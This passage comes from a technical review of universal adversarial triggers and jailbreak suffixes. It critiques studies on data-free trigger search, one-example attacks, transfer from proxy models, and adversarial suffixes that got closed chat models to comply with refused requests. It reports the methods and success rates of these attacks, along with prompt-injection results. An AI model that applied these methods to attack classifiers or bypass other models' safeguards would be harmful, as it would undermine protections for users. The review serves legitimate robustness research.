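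| Neutral (ESIM 88%, DA 80%) | Real pairs | shark: 18% / 28% | moon: 17% / 13% | spacecraft: 12% / 8.4% |
| | Impressions | skydiving: 14% / 20% | orangutan: 12% / 75% | spacecraft: 12% / 8.4% |
| | Hypothesis-only impressions | sleep: 11% / 19% | drowning: 15% / 29% | spacecraft: 12% / 8.4% |
| Contradiction (ESIM 79%, DA 85%) | Real pairs | expert: 64% / 73% | siblings: 66% / 68% | championship: 65% / 74% |
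| | Impressions | inanimate: 67% / 82% | final: 66% / 68% | championships: 68% / 85% |
| | Hypothesis-only impressions | humans: 70% / 79% | semifinals: 68% / 74% | championship: 65% / 74% |

On ESIM, having the data made almost no difference. The attacker without data did slightly better on entailment and neutral pairs and slightly worse on contradictions, and the searches with and without data sometimes found the same word. Leaving out the premise also made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that SNLI models can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone.

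The table does not show whether the attacker got the label they wanted. Singla and colleagues describe the entailment attack as one towards "neutral", but they report only how often the model was still right. The trigger "nobody" would have failed almost completely as an attack towards "neutral" on the DA model of 2019, which nearly always responded to it with "contradiction". These figures can therefore support a threat model in which any error counts as success, but not one in which the attacker needs a particular label.

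SNLI is also a weak test of the method because it is so easy to attack. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested random words as a baseline on an SNLI model that is probably the same ESIM model, since its starting accuracies match. The random word "zombie" cut entailment accuracy from 90.96% to 0.18%, and "sisters" cut it to 0.60%. On neutral pairs, "rats" and "no" cut accuracy to 10.4% and 3.5%, lower than any of the data-free words in the table did. On contradictions, two random words left accuracy at about 66%, roughly the same as MINIMAL did.

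These were presumably the best of many random draws, because the random words that Verma and Agarwal tried lowered another model's entailment accuracy by only 19 points. An attacker still needs a way to pick out the effective ones. But if trying random words works this well, the SNLI results mostly confirm that the models are fragile, and we can learn little from them about how much information the impressions contain.

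### Paraphrases: weaker than the text claims

The third task gives a more sober picture. The target on MRPC was ALBERT, the only model in the paper with the transformer design that current language models use. It classified 89.9% of pairs correctly before the attack. Singla and colleagues write that three-word triggers reduced accuracy on both classes "by more than 70%", but the figures in their table are much smaller:

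- On pairs that are paraphrases, "insisting sacrificing either" lowered accuracy from 95% to 45%.
- On pairs that are not, "waistband interests stomped" lowered it from 80.9% to 61.6%.

These are drops of 50 and about 19 percentage points, or 53% and 24% of the starting accuracy, so neither calculation gives 70%. The table is the better source because it lists the trigger and both accuracies for each direction.

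MRPC has only two labels, so any misclassification gives the attacker the label they wanted. The attack succeeded on 55% of the paraphrases and 38.4% of the non-paraphrases, but ALBERT already misclassified 19.1% of the non-paraphrases without a trigger. These figures come without a comparison to a trigger built from real MRPC pairs, so we can't tell whether the attack was weaker because it lacked data or because ALBERT is harder to fool with three words.

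### Moving a trigger to another model

Singla and colleagues say that their triggers transfer "remarkably well" from ESIM to DA. This is true of all six data-free words on entailment pairs, but on the other classes it depends on the word. "Orangutan" cut ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs to 12%, but cut DA's only from 80% to 75%. "Championships" lowered ESIM's accuracy on contradictions by 11 points but did not lower DA's. Triggers from real data also transferred unevenly. "Whatsoever" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.6% for ESIM but only to 43% for DA.

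An attacker who has ESIM's weights but no access to DA can't tell whether "orangutan" or "spacecraft" will work better on DA, because both reduce ESIM's accuracy to 12%. On DA, one barely changes accuracy and the other cuts it to 8.4%. A few queries to DA would show which word works. A threat model that uses the transfer results should therefore either let the attacker test several words on the target or use the average result over the words rather than the best result.

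### The method cannot run on the API that motivates it

Singla and colleagues justify the data-free setting by arguing that attacks that need the training data are unrealistic, because customers of commercial services such as Google's Natural Language API never see those data. But these customers don't see the weights either, which both steps of MINIMAL need to compute gradients at the embedding layer.

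According to Google Cloud's documentation, *Analyzing Sentiment*, the service returns the detected language, along with a score and a magnitude for the whole text and for each sentence. A positive score means positive sentiment and a negative score means negative sentiment. For the text "Enjoy your vacation!", the score and magnitude are both 0.8. The reply contains no gradients or embeddings, so customers have what this report calls score access, whereas MINIMAL requires white-box access.

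An attacker could try to build impressions from the scores alone, by changing a word and checking whether the score changes, but this would take many more queries. An attacker who has the weights can rank the whole vocabulary with one backward pass. Without them, testing each of 20,000 words in each position of a ten-word sequence would take 200,000 queries for a single round on a single impression, and the SNLI attack used 400 impressions. A more efficient search would need far fewer queries, but it would be a different attack. Google Cloud also requires a separate request for each document, and its examples send an access token with every request, so the provider could link many near-identical texts to one account.

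The remaining option is to run MINIMAL on another model and hope that the trigger transfers. The attacker could download a similar classifier or train a proxy model on the API's answers. The paper's transfer tests don't match either case very well, because both tests moved triggers between models that shared a training set (SST in one, SNLI in the other). An outsider has no reason to assume that a commercial service trained its model on either dataset. Training a proxy also requires texts and API queries, which "data-free" seems to rule out.

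MINIMAL therefore removes the need for data, but the attacker still needs the model's weights, which makes the attack gray-box in NIST's terms. Against a sentiment API, data is the easier requirement to meet, since anyone can collect film reviews but hardly anyone can get the provider's weights.

The method is much better suited to attacking a model that a company fine-tunes on private records and then publishes. If the model classifies hospital notes or a bank's fraud alerts, for example, outsiders may have little idea what the inputs look like. An attacker would still need to know the input format and what each output label means, but a published model's documentation normally explains both. Singla and colleagues tested the method only on public datasets of ordinary English, so it is unclear how well impressions work on such specialised text.

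### Are a dataset and a model interchangeable?

Singla and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that an attacker can find triggers "given either dataset or a well-trained model", meaning a model that captures the distribution of its training data well. They argue that the model has learned the dataset's artefacts, so an attacker can extract them from the data by counting or from the weights by gradient search.

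Wallace and colleagues had already supplied the evidence for the dataset half with the SNLI triggers they found by counting words. For the model half, Singla and colleagues checked whether the words in the impressions are artefacts. They first measured how much each word narrows down the label, using entropy:

$$H(Y \mid w) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(Y = k \mid w)\,\log_2 p(Y = k \mid w)$$

Here *w* is a word, *Y* the label and *K* the number of classes. In a three-class task, a word that appears equally often with every label has an entropy of about 1.58 bits, and a word that appears with only one label has zero entropy. Impression words had lower entropy than 350 words drawn at random from each dataset's vocabulary.

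Singla and colleagues also ranked each word by its PMI with its own class, because entropy doesn't show which label a word points to. The hand-picked examples "naked", "sleeping" and "tv", all from contradiction impressions, rank above the 99.9th percentile. The average percentile over all impression words is between 68 and 71 for the three SNLI classes, between 74 and 78 for SST and between 77 and 82 for MRPC. Words picked at random from the vocabulary would average about 50. The impressions thus lean towards artefacts but contain plenty of other words. Singla and colleagues call the percentiles "very high", but that is true only of the best ones. MRPC has the highest averages and the weakest attack, which counts somewhat against the idea that artefacts explain the triggers, although percentiles from different datasets aren't strictly comparable.

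The most direct test, against ESIM, skips the trigger search. Singla and colleagues took the first word of every impression of one class, screened these words on the impressions of a second class, and prepended the best ones to real SNLI hypotheses from the second class.

| Words from impressions of | Real pairs attacked | Accuracy before | Accuracy with each of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Entailment | 91% | 0.1%, 0.9%, 0.5% |
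| Contradiction | Entailment | 91% | 5%, 2%, 9% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 88% | 14%, 21%, 9% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 88% | 77%, 68%, 83% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 79% | 69%, 67%, 65% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 79% | 70%, 71%, 70% |

An attacker with the weights can get most of the effect on entailment pairs from the first step alone. The words include "nap", which fits the crowd workers' habit of writing false hypotheses about people sleeping.

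In their text, Singla and colleagues reverse this result. They write that entailment words cut accuracy on contradiction pairs from 91% to below 10%, and that contradiction words did no appreciable harm to any other class. But ESIM starts at 91% on entailment pairs and only 79% on contradiction pairs, so the drop was in entailment pairs and contradiction words caused it, as in 2019. Their argument that contradiction is robust because it lacks artefacts rests partly on this mistake. The table doesn't support that argument, because contradiction words do a great deal of damage to other classes, while entailment words do little.

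The claim that data and model are interchangeable holds up well for entailment pairs in SNLI, where either is enough to bring accuracy close to zero, but it is doubtful as a general rule. On SQuAD, counting words in the dataset had produced much weaker triggers than using a model's gradients, although an attacker with the dataset could train a model on it and use that. On MRPC, the model's weights alone gave a partial success at best. Word counts also apply in principle to any model trained on the dataset, while triggers mined from one model may, like "orangutan", hardly work on another.

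### Publishing the weights and keeping the data private

A company that releases a model's weights but withholds its training data should not count on that secrecy as a defense against triggers. An attacker can make up examples, which worked about as well as real ones on SST and SNLI. Withholding the data may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the privacy of the people in it, since the made-up SNLI examples, at least, are nothing like the sentences that crowd workers wrote.

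Later work suggests that an outsider can also use the weights to find a usable substitute for the data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows roughly how the developer ran the training. Many open-weight releases include both sets of weights. The attacker uses the fine-tuned model to label a large collection of public text. They then compute how training on each text would change the weights, and pick a set of texts whose combined effect would move the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

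With 1,000 passages chosen from Wikipedia in this way, Morris and colleagues trained new models and tested them on the original tasks:

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.62% | 80.05% | 88.32% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.15% | 59.91% | 88.01% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.21% | 63.79% | 80.87% |

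The substitute is good for news topics and poor for film reviews, where guessing would already be right about 50% of the time. Wikipedia contains little that resembles a film review, so a better-matched collection might work better. The figures slightly overstate what an attacker without data could achieve, because Morris and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best version of each new model. They measured how well the new models perform on the task and did not test whether triggers built on the selected texts work. A company that trains a model from scratch and publishes only the final weights falls outside this threat model, but it is still exposed to MINIMAL, which needs only those weights.

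Swapnil Parekh, who co-wrote the MINIMAL paper, has since described the work in an undated web post, *Finding the Cheat Code*. He now focuses mainly on model hubs, the sites where developers share fine-tuned models, and points out that anyone can derive a trigger from a model that millions of people have already downloaded. The paper's results support this case best. He also describes the exposed weights as "distributed, downloaded, served via API, or extracted through repeated queries", which again groups together very different kinds of access. An API customer does not have the weights, and someone who has extracted a model generally has an imitation of it, so a trigger found on the imitation may not transfer to the original.

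In his post, Parekh also explains the triggers differently from the paper. Singla and colleagues blamed dataset artefacts and hoped for better-designed datasets. Parekh attributes the weakness to how training shapes the model's parameters, and he would rather change pre-training so that a few words cannot override everything else the model has learned. He says the team tried several input-filtering defenses and found that they reduced accuracy on ordinary text too much, but he gives no figures. For SNLI, the older explanation is better supported, since just counting words in the dataset produces triggers nearly as strong as those found using the model's weights.

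He also warns that developers who test a model only with data-based attacks will overestimate its robustness. The SNLI results don't support this, because triggers from real pairs and triggers from impressions did about the same damage to ESIM. A developer who ran only the data-based attack would have measured the weakness correctly, and would have been wrong only to assume that an outsider needs the data to exploit it.

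## One example instead of thousands: how many samples a trigger needs

MINIMAL replaced SNLI's real sentence pairs with 400 artificial ones. In the same year, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) cut the number to a single text in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*. The attacker has the target model's weights and one text from outside the class the model should be made to choose. For example, to make a model label positive film reviews as negative, the attacker needs one positive review, which they can write themselves.

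Li and colleagues call the attack "data-free" because of this option, but in their experiments they instead took the first suitable text from the test data. A hand-written review would probably work about as well, since the method only requires a text from another class. They report results for just one starting text per dataset, so we can't tell how much the results depend on which text the attacker has.

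### Ten altered copies of one text

The 2019 search ranks replacement words by a gradient averaged over a batch of examples. A gradient from a single example can mislead the search because it reflects what would change the model's answer on that one review, which may not work on others. It is also sensitive to small details of the input, because the slope of a neural network's output can change a lot over a tiny distance.

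Li and colleagues tackle the second problem. They put the current trigger in front of the example, convert the whole text to embeddings *e*, and make *K* = 10 altered copies. They tried two ways of doing this:

$$\text{noise: } e_i = e + \eta_i,\quad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) \qquad\qquad \text{path: } e_i = \frac{i}{K}\, e$$

The noise variant adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the embeddings. The path variant multiplies all the numbers by 0.1, then 0.2, and so on up to 1, so the copies lie on a straight line from near zero to the real text. Most of these copies don't correspond to any words, but an attacker with the weights can feed embeddings straight into the model. The attacker averages the ten gradients, ranks the vocabulary as in the 2019 search, updates the trigger, and repeats this for at most ten rounds.

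Suppose one number in the gradient should be −2, but the network's roughness typically throws off a single measurement by 3. The attacker could easily get a positive number and rank the words in the wrong order. If the errors at the ten copies are independent, averaging divides the typical error by √10, or about 3.2, which brings it below 1. But all ten copies come from the same review, so averaging does little to correct for whatever is unusual about that review.

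### Success and failure by architecture

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier. An LSTM processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the text to detect short word patterns. A self-attention model relates each word to all the others, as transformers do, although the one they tested had only one self-attention layer.

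They attacked these models on SST-2 (the two-label version of SST), Yelp reviews and AG News. The attacker wanted the models to answer "negative" on the first two datasets and "Business" on the third. The table gives attack success rates for models without pre-trained embeddings, with the 2019 search as the data-based comparison.

| Dataset | Model | Data-based | One example, noise | One example, path |
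|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LSTM | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| | CNN | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| | Self-attention | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 55% | 26% | 100% |
| | CNN | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Self-attention | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| AG News | LSTM | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| | CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Self-attention | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Against the SST-2 LSTM, the attack worked as well with one review as with the full data. Against the Yelp LSTM, it worked better with one review if the attacker used the path variant. Against the Yelp CNN, both one-review variants failed completely, while the attack with the full data always succeeded.

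Li and colleagues do not explain the CNN failures, but the models' design may be the cause. Each filter scores every short stretch of the text, and the model keeps only each filter's highest score. If those scores all come from the review itself, the gradient for the trigger words is zero, and the search has no information for choosing better ones. Noise as small as 0.01 would rarely change which stretch scores highest. A batch of different reviews is more likely to include some in which a stretch containing trigger words does.

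They also tested each design with three kinds of pre-trained embeddings (GloVe, FastText and BERT), which makes 36 models in all. The data-based attack had some success on 33 of them. The better of the two one-example variants reached at least 90% of the data-based success rate on 23 of those 33, and at least half of it on 31. But this comparison, which Li and colleagues also use, relies on choosing the better variant after seeing the results. An attacker who always used noise would have reached the 90% mark on 19 models, and one who always used the path variant on 15. Since the two variants' success rates often differ by as much as 0% and 100%, an attacker could usually choose between them by trying both triggers on a few more hand-written reviews. An attacker therefore realistically needs a handful of examples rather than one.

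Some of the lower success rates may not be due to the attack. Li and colleagues count every text that the model assigns to the target class, but they don't report how many it assigned there without a trigger, so a success rate of 15% could consist largely of ordinary mistakes. They also say they banned sentiment words, but the trigger words they list for Yelp include "Horrible" and "inedible", which would make almost any restaurant review more negative.

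The one-example search and the search with data shared 16 of 21 trigger words on SST-2, compared with 2 of 6 on AG News and 1 of 8 on Yelp. Li and colleagues suspect that the overlap is lower on AG News and Yelp because their vocabularies are much larger, at about 114,000 and 747,000 words, against 17,000 for SST-2. The SST-2 overlap suggests that most of the information comes from the model's weights and that the example only gives the search a starting point.

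Li and colleagues say that MINIMAL's class impressions make the search converge faster but "are not necessary". They base this on their own experiments, for which they give no figures. They did not test SNLI, so their results can't be compared directly with MINIMAL's on that task. One-example attacks would probably work well on entailment pairs, where even random words can be highly effective, but they might not work as well on contradictions.

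### What extra examples buy

Earlier researchers used the 9,000 SNLI examples, but nobody measured whether the search needs that many. The search also doesn't use them all at once. Each step scores candidate words on a small random batch of the attacker's data, according to *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), a paper on detecting triggers.

A larger pool makes the gradient more representative, but it also lets the attacker measure more precisely how well a trigger works. If a trigger leaves the model with true accuracy *p*, and the attacker measures it on *n* randomly chosen examples, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

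$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a trigger that reduces a model's accuracy to 5%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.4 with 3,000. An attacker with 100 examples would typically measure an accuracy between 1% and 9%, and one with 3,000 would measure between 4% and 6%, so both would conclude that the trigger works.

Ten examples are usually enough to tell a good trigger from a useless one. If a model is normally right 90% of the time and the trigger has no effect, the chance of five or more errors in ten examples is about 1 in 600. A trigger that cuts accuracy to 5% would almost always cause at least five.

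Thousands of examples help an attacker choose between two very strong triggers. In the 2019 experiments, "nobody" left the DA model with 0.15% accuracy on entailment pairs and "never" left it with 1.07%. On 3,000 pairs, the attacker would expect about 5 correct answers with "nobody" and 32 with "never", a clear difference. On 100 pairs, they would expect zero or one with either word. But few attackers would care which of the two they used.

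### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

Small samples cause a further problem when the attacker tries many triggers and keeps the one with the best score. Some triggers score well by luck, and this selection favours them.

Some figures from Song and colleagues give a sense of the scale. For negative SST reviews, they generated 256 candidate triggers of eight words, which left the model with 23% accuracy on average. Imagine that all 256 were really equally good, so that each had a true accuracy of 23%. If chance affected each score independently, the best one would look like this:

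| Examples used for scoring | Standard error | Accuracy the best of 256 would appear to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4 points | usually 0% |
| 100 | 4.2 points | about 12% |
| 430 | 2.0 points | about 17% |
| 3,000 | 0.8 points | about 21% |

With 20 examples, there is about a 75% chance that at least one trigger would appear to fool the model every time, even though the model would still get 23% of new reviews right. The real effect would be somewhat smaller because the attacker scores all the triggers on the same reviews, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

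The remedy is to choose the trigger on one set of examples and measure it on another. Song and colleagues did this, and their SST results show little sign of the problem, although their development set has only about 430 reviews per class. In eleven of their twelve SST comparisons, test accuracy was within 2.5 points of development accuracy, and more often below it than above. The twelfth development figure, 77.79% against 15.51% on the test set, looks like a misprint. Accuracy across the 256 candidate triggers had a standard deviation of 10 points, whereas sampling error on 430 reviews would produce a standard deviation of only about 2, so the best scores belonged mostly to triggers that really were better.

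Arockiaraj and colleagues measured their SST triggers only on subsets of the development set, although SST also has a test set of 2,210 sentences. If they also chose their triggers on those reviews, their figures overstate how well the attack works, though probably only slightly, because there are several hundred reviews per class. With 20 reviews, the same practice would make the results almost worthless.

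We can also calculate how many examples would rule out bad luck across every possible trigger. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, an attacker who wants all *M* possible triggers to have measured accuracies within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs at most

$$n = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. For one-word triggers from a vocabulary of 20,000, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives about 2,700. That happens to be close to the number of SNLI development pairs per class. For three-word triggers there are eight trillion possible strings, but the number of examples rises only to about 6,700, because *M* enters through its logarithm. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an attacker who just wants one trigger that works needs far fewer. It helps to explain why short triggers chosen on a few thousand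 pairs carry over so well to new ones.

### Measured curves, and where they are missing

An experiment could settle the question directly by building word triggers for SNLI from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 pairs, repeating each search with different random samples, and testing all the triggers on the same held-out data. No published study seems to have done this, and the closest results come from related problems.

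*Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) varied the share of SST-2's training data from 10% to 90% and found that 10% was enough for comparable performance. The smaller version of that training set has 6,920 reviews, so even the smallest share tested was at least 690 examples. The attack also changes the embeddings directly instead of adding words, so an attacker couldn't carry it out by typing text.

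In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the 2019 search to help a model rather than mislead it. They looked for a few fixed words that make a general-purpose language model classify texts correctly without further training. They tried 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and repeated each search ten times on different samples. On a language inference dataset called SICK-E, the words found with ten examples gave better average accuracy than retraining the model on the same ten. To guard against lucky choices, they proposed words on one batch, scored them on another, selected the final string on development data and reported results on a test set.

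In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023), Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues got much weaker results with the same method on two other inference datasets. They used 10 to 200 examples, with four random samples of each size. Even with 200, average accuracy was 68.3% on CommitmentBank and only 37.7% on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

These helpful words must get the model to distinguish three kinds of sentence pair. This is harder than what a trigger must do, since a trigger can succeed by pushing every pair towards the same answer. A failure with 200 examples on MNLI is therefore weak evidence that a trigger would need more than 200.

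Image attacks clearly benefit from more data. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), a perturbation built from 50 images fooled a model on 17.1% of new images, and one built from a fifth of the training set fooled it on 80.2%. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) also found that larger samples helped, but reported a success rate above 50% with just 32 images. Text triggers may well need fewer examples, because choosing one to three words leaves much less room to overfit a small sample than setting the thousands of numbers in an image perturbation.

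Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a document so that a model reading it for a user does what the attacker wants. Using the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model, and five training examples, they built strings that achieved the attacker's goal about 50% of the time on average across 1,400 test cases from seven tasks, compared with 0% for hand-written injections. The rate was 81% when the attacker wanted one fixed response, but about 35% when the response also had to address the user's request. These results are for five examples only, so they don't show how the success rate changes with the number of examples.

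The strings also worked on summarisation, although the five training examples did not include that instruction. Liu and colleagues used five examples throughout, so it is unclear whether one would have been enough or fifty would have worked much better. They acknowledge that a filter for improbable text works against their attack, but argue that such filters take a lot of compute to run.

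## Triggers built on other models and moved to the target

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had the target model's weights. To attack a closed model, an attacker can instead build a trigger on a proxy model whose weights they have, and send only the finished trigger to the target. This works if the trigger transfers, meaning it also succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on.

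A trigger can transfer only if the two models share a weakness. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) mentions one explanation from research on images, that different models tend to learn the same fragile clues. The word "nobody" is such a clue in the SNLI dataset.

A proxy may have the same training data, pre-trained embeddings, architecture or refusal training method as its target. Few experiments change just one of these, so it is often hard to tell which made a trigger transfer.

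### Classifiers trained on the same data

In all the SNLI transfer results so far, the source and target models were both trained on SNLI. This includes the 2019 attack on DA-ELMo and the data-free triggers transferred from ESIM to DA. Models trained on the same sentences can pick up the same artefacts, even if their designs differ. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can get the target's training data, a close substitute, or a model that someone else trained on either. These are easy to get for SNLI but would be much harder to get for a classifier trained on private records.

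Li and colleagues, whose one-example attack needed the target's weights, also tested how well their triggers transfer. They built triggers on LSTM classifiers with three kinds of pre-trained embeddings (FastText, GloVe and BERT) and tried them on LSTM, CNN and self-attention models with each kind. They report a normalised success rate:

$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{\text{success of the moved trigger on the target}}{\text{success of a trigger built on the target itself}}$$

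A value of 1 means the proxy was as useful to the attacker as the target's own weights. Each table cell gives three numbers, for the LSTM, CNN and self-attention targets in that order.

| Trigger built on | Dataset | GloVe targets | FastText targets | BERT targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe LSTM | Yelp | 1 / 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.31 / 0.07 / 0 | 0.43 / 0.08 / 0 |
| | SST-2 | 1 / 0.96 / 1 | 0.96 / 1 / 0.82 | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.12 |
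| FastText LSTM | Yelp | 0.20 / 0 / 0.05 | 1 / 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.08 / 0 |
| | SST-2 | 0.70 / 0.91 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 0.93 | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.12 |
| BERT LSTM | Yelp | 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.10 / 0.02 | 1 / 0.67 / 0.70 |
| | SST-2 | 0 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 1 / 1.16 / 1.56 |

Li and colleagues conclude that triggers transfer best between models with the same embeddings. This is mostly true on Yelp, but on SST-2 triggers also transferred easily between FastText and GloVe models, though not between these and the BERT models. FastText and GloVe both give each word one fixed embedding, while BERT's embeddings depend on the surrounding words, so the proxy may only need the same type of embedding as the target.

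The normalised rate can make a weak attack look strong. The highest value in the table, 1.56, is for a BERT self-attention model. A trigger built directly on that model fooled it only about 15% of the time, so the moved trigger fooled it roughly 23% of the time. Li and colleagues explain the measure using the FastText trigger on Yelp, which scored 0.44 because it succeeded on 6% of texts, compared with 14% for a trigger built on the target.

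Even that 6% may not be caused by the trigger. The FastText and GloVe triggers had very different effects on the other Yelp models, so they were different triggers, but they produced almost identical numbers on all six BERT targets. Most likely, neither trigger had any effect, and the numbers are just the rate at which the BERT models make this mistake anyway.

The experiment also favours the attacker in two ways. First, Li and colleagues kept the pre-trained embeddings fixed during training, so two models that started with the same embeddings still had identical values afterwards. A target whose developer adjusted the embeddings during training would have less in common with the attacker's proxy. Second, both models in each test learned from the same dataset. Yelp and SST-2 are both sentiment datasets, but the table has no test of a Yelp trigger on an SST-2 model.

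It is also unclear whether embeddings generally matter more than architecture. Li and colleagues note that another team found the opposite, though it studied attacks on one input at a time.

### The same task with different data

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker can train on the target's data. The attacker sends no queries to the target while building the attack and trains a proxy model on a different dataset for the same task. To attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, for example, the attacker trains the proxy on another collection.

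The proxy is GPT-2 with a small added layer that classifies text. The attacker trains only this layer, which has about 1,000 parameters. GPT-2 then keeps the first half of a text and writes a new second half, while the proxy's gradients steer it towards words that lead to the wrong label. Each text needs its own rewrite, so this isn't a universal trigger. The attacker can submit only one version of each text.

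The main experiment targeted BERT classifiers. The table lists the success rates for two of the tasks, spam filtering and detecting sensitive company information, along with the number of labelled texts in the proxy's training set.

| Task | Target trained on | Proxy trained on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Assassin | Enron (16,159 texts) | 5.1% |
| Spam | Enron | Assassin (2,081 texts) | 0.7% |
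| Sensitive information | EDENCE | FAS (33,814 texts) | 54.6% |
| Sensitive information | FAS | EDENCE (51,098 texts) | 43.3% |

Transfer without shared training data is therefore possible, but its success varies greatly by task. Length may explain part of the difference. The spam emails average about 310 words, so half an email still contains plenty of evidence that it is spam, while the sensitive texts average 22 to 29 words. Na and colleagues say the datasets come from independent sources but don't measure how similar the paired datasets are.

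On the same four datasets, five attacks that query the target succeeded at most 3.4% of the time, but Na and colleagues allowed them only ten queries per text. The comparison is therefore useful for targets that block users very quickly, but of little use for others.

Rewriting half the text can also change its correct label. In the paper's example, a sentence says that two people belonged to the office of Enron's chairman, and the rewritten version says only that they belonged to the same Enron group. The new sentence contains less information, so a classifier could reasonably call it less sensitive. Na and colleagues asked four people to label 50 original and 50 rewritten FAS texts. They labeled 84% of the originals and 82% of the rewrites correctly, which suggests that most labels still applied after rewriting. They rated how well the rewrites preserved the original meaning at 3.84 out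 of 5.

The rewrites also fooled general-purpose language models that had no training on the task. On HSOL, a dataset of toxic posts, the success rate was about 43% against Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, but 8.8% against DeepSeek-7B. On spam it ranged from 2.9% to 13.0%. The toxic posts average only 14 words, and the rewrites scored 0.53 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 would mean no change. If some rewrites removed the insult, several models would be right to change their answer, and this would look like transfer.

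A "query-free" attacker must still know the target's task. The attackers here also had between 2,000 and 51,000 labelled examples of it, but they didn't need the target's weights, outputs or training data.

### Chat models in 2023

Chat models have no single task dataset, so a proxy model has to resemble its target in other ways. The best-known transfer experiment on chat models is by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They looked for a suffix, a string added after a request, that would make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. They used gradients to rank replacement words or word pieces, as the 2019 trigger search did.

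The objective was to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. Zou and colleagues expected a model that began this way to usually go on to answer the request. The objective doesn't specify the rest of the answer, so the attacker doesn't need an example of the harmful content.

They built each suffix using 25 harmful requests. They built two of the suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests to closed models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Anthropic (Claude 1 and 2) and Google (PaLM-2).

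| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and a plain instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
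| Several suffixes in turn until one works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row has the most striking results, but it assumes an attacker with more access than the other rows do. Zou and colleagues tried up to four suffixes on each request, the three above and a longer one that joined them, and stopped when one worked. The attacker must therefore be able to send several queries and see the answers. For PaLM-2, they also generated eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied. With one suffix and one try on GPT-3.5, the best of the three shorter suffixes succeeded 47.4% of the time and the longer one 79.6%. On GPT-4, the longer suffix succeeded 24.2% of the time and the best shorter one 34.5%. Other parts of the paper give slightly different figures for the last row, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

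The attacker also can't tell from the proxy models alone when to stop searching. When Zou and colleagues tracked the four-model search, transfer to closed models first improved and then got worse, even as the suffix kept fitting the open proxies better. An attacker who keeps the suffix that works best on the proxies may therefore pick one that has overfitted to them.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, making it partly a copy of ChatGPT. Research on image models had found that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the better Vicuna suffix did about as well on PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, though the eight answers per request may have inflated the PaLM-2 result. Zou and colleagues suggested testing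 the idea with similar copies of Claude and GPT-4.

These results apply to systems now several generations old. Zou and colleagues also told the companies about the attack before publishing it and expected their examples to stop working.

### Thirteen open models

The 2023 paper's title describes the attacks as "universal and transferable". Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), using the same search method and again 25 requests. They built three triggers on each of the model combinations that had worked best in 2023.

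Meade and colleagues also measured success differently. According to them, any answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success in the 2023 experiments. In their own experiments, they used another language model to judge whether the answer was harmful, and they subtracted the success rate without the trigger. They also averaged over the three triggers, whereas most of the 2023 figures came from the best suffix or from trying several.

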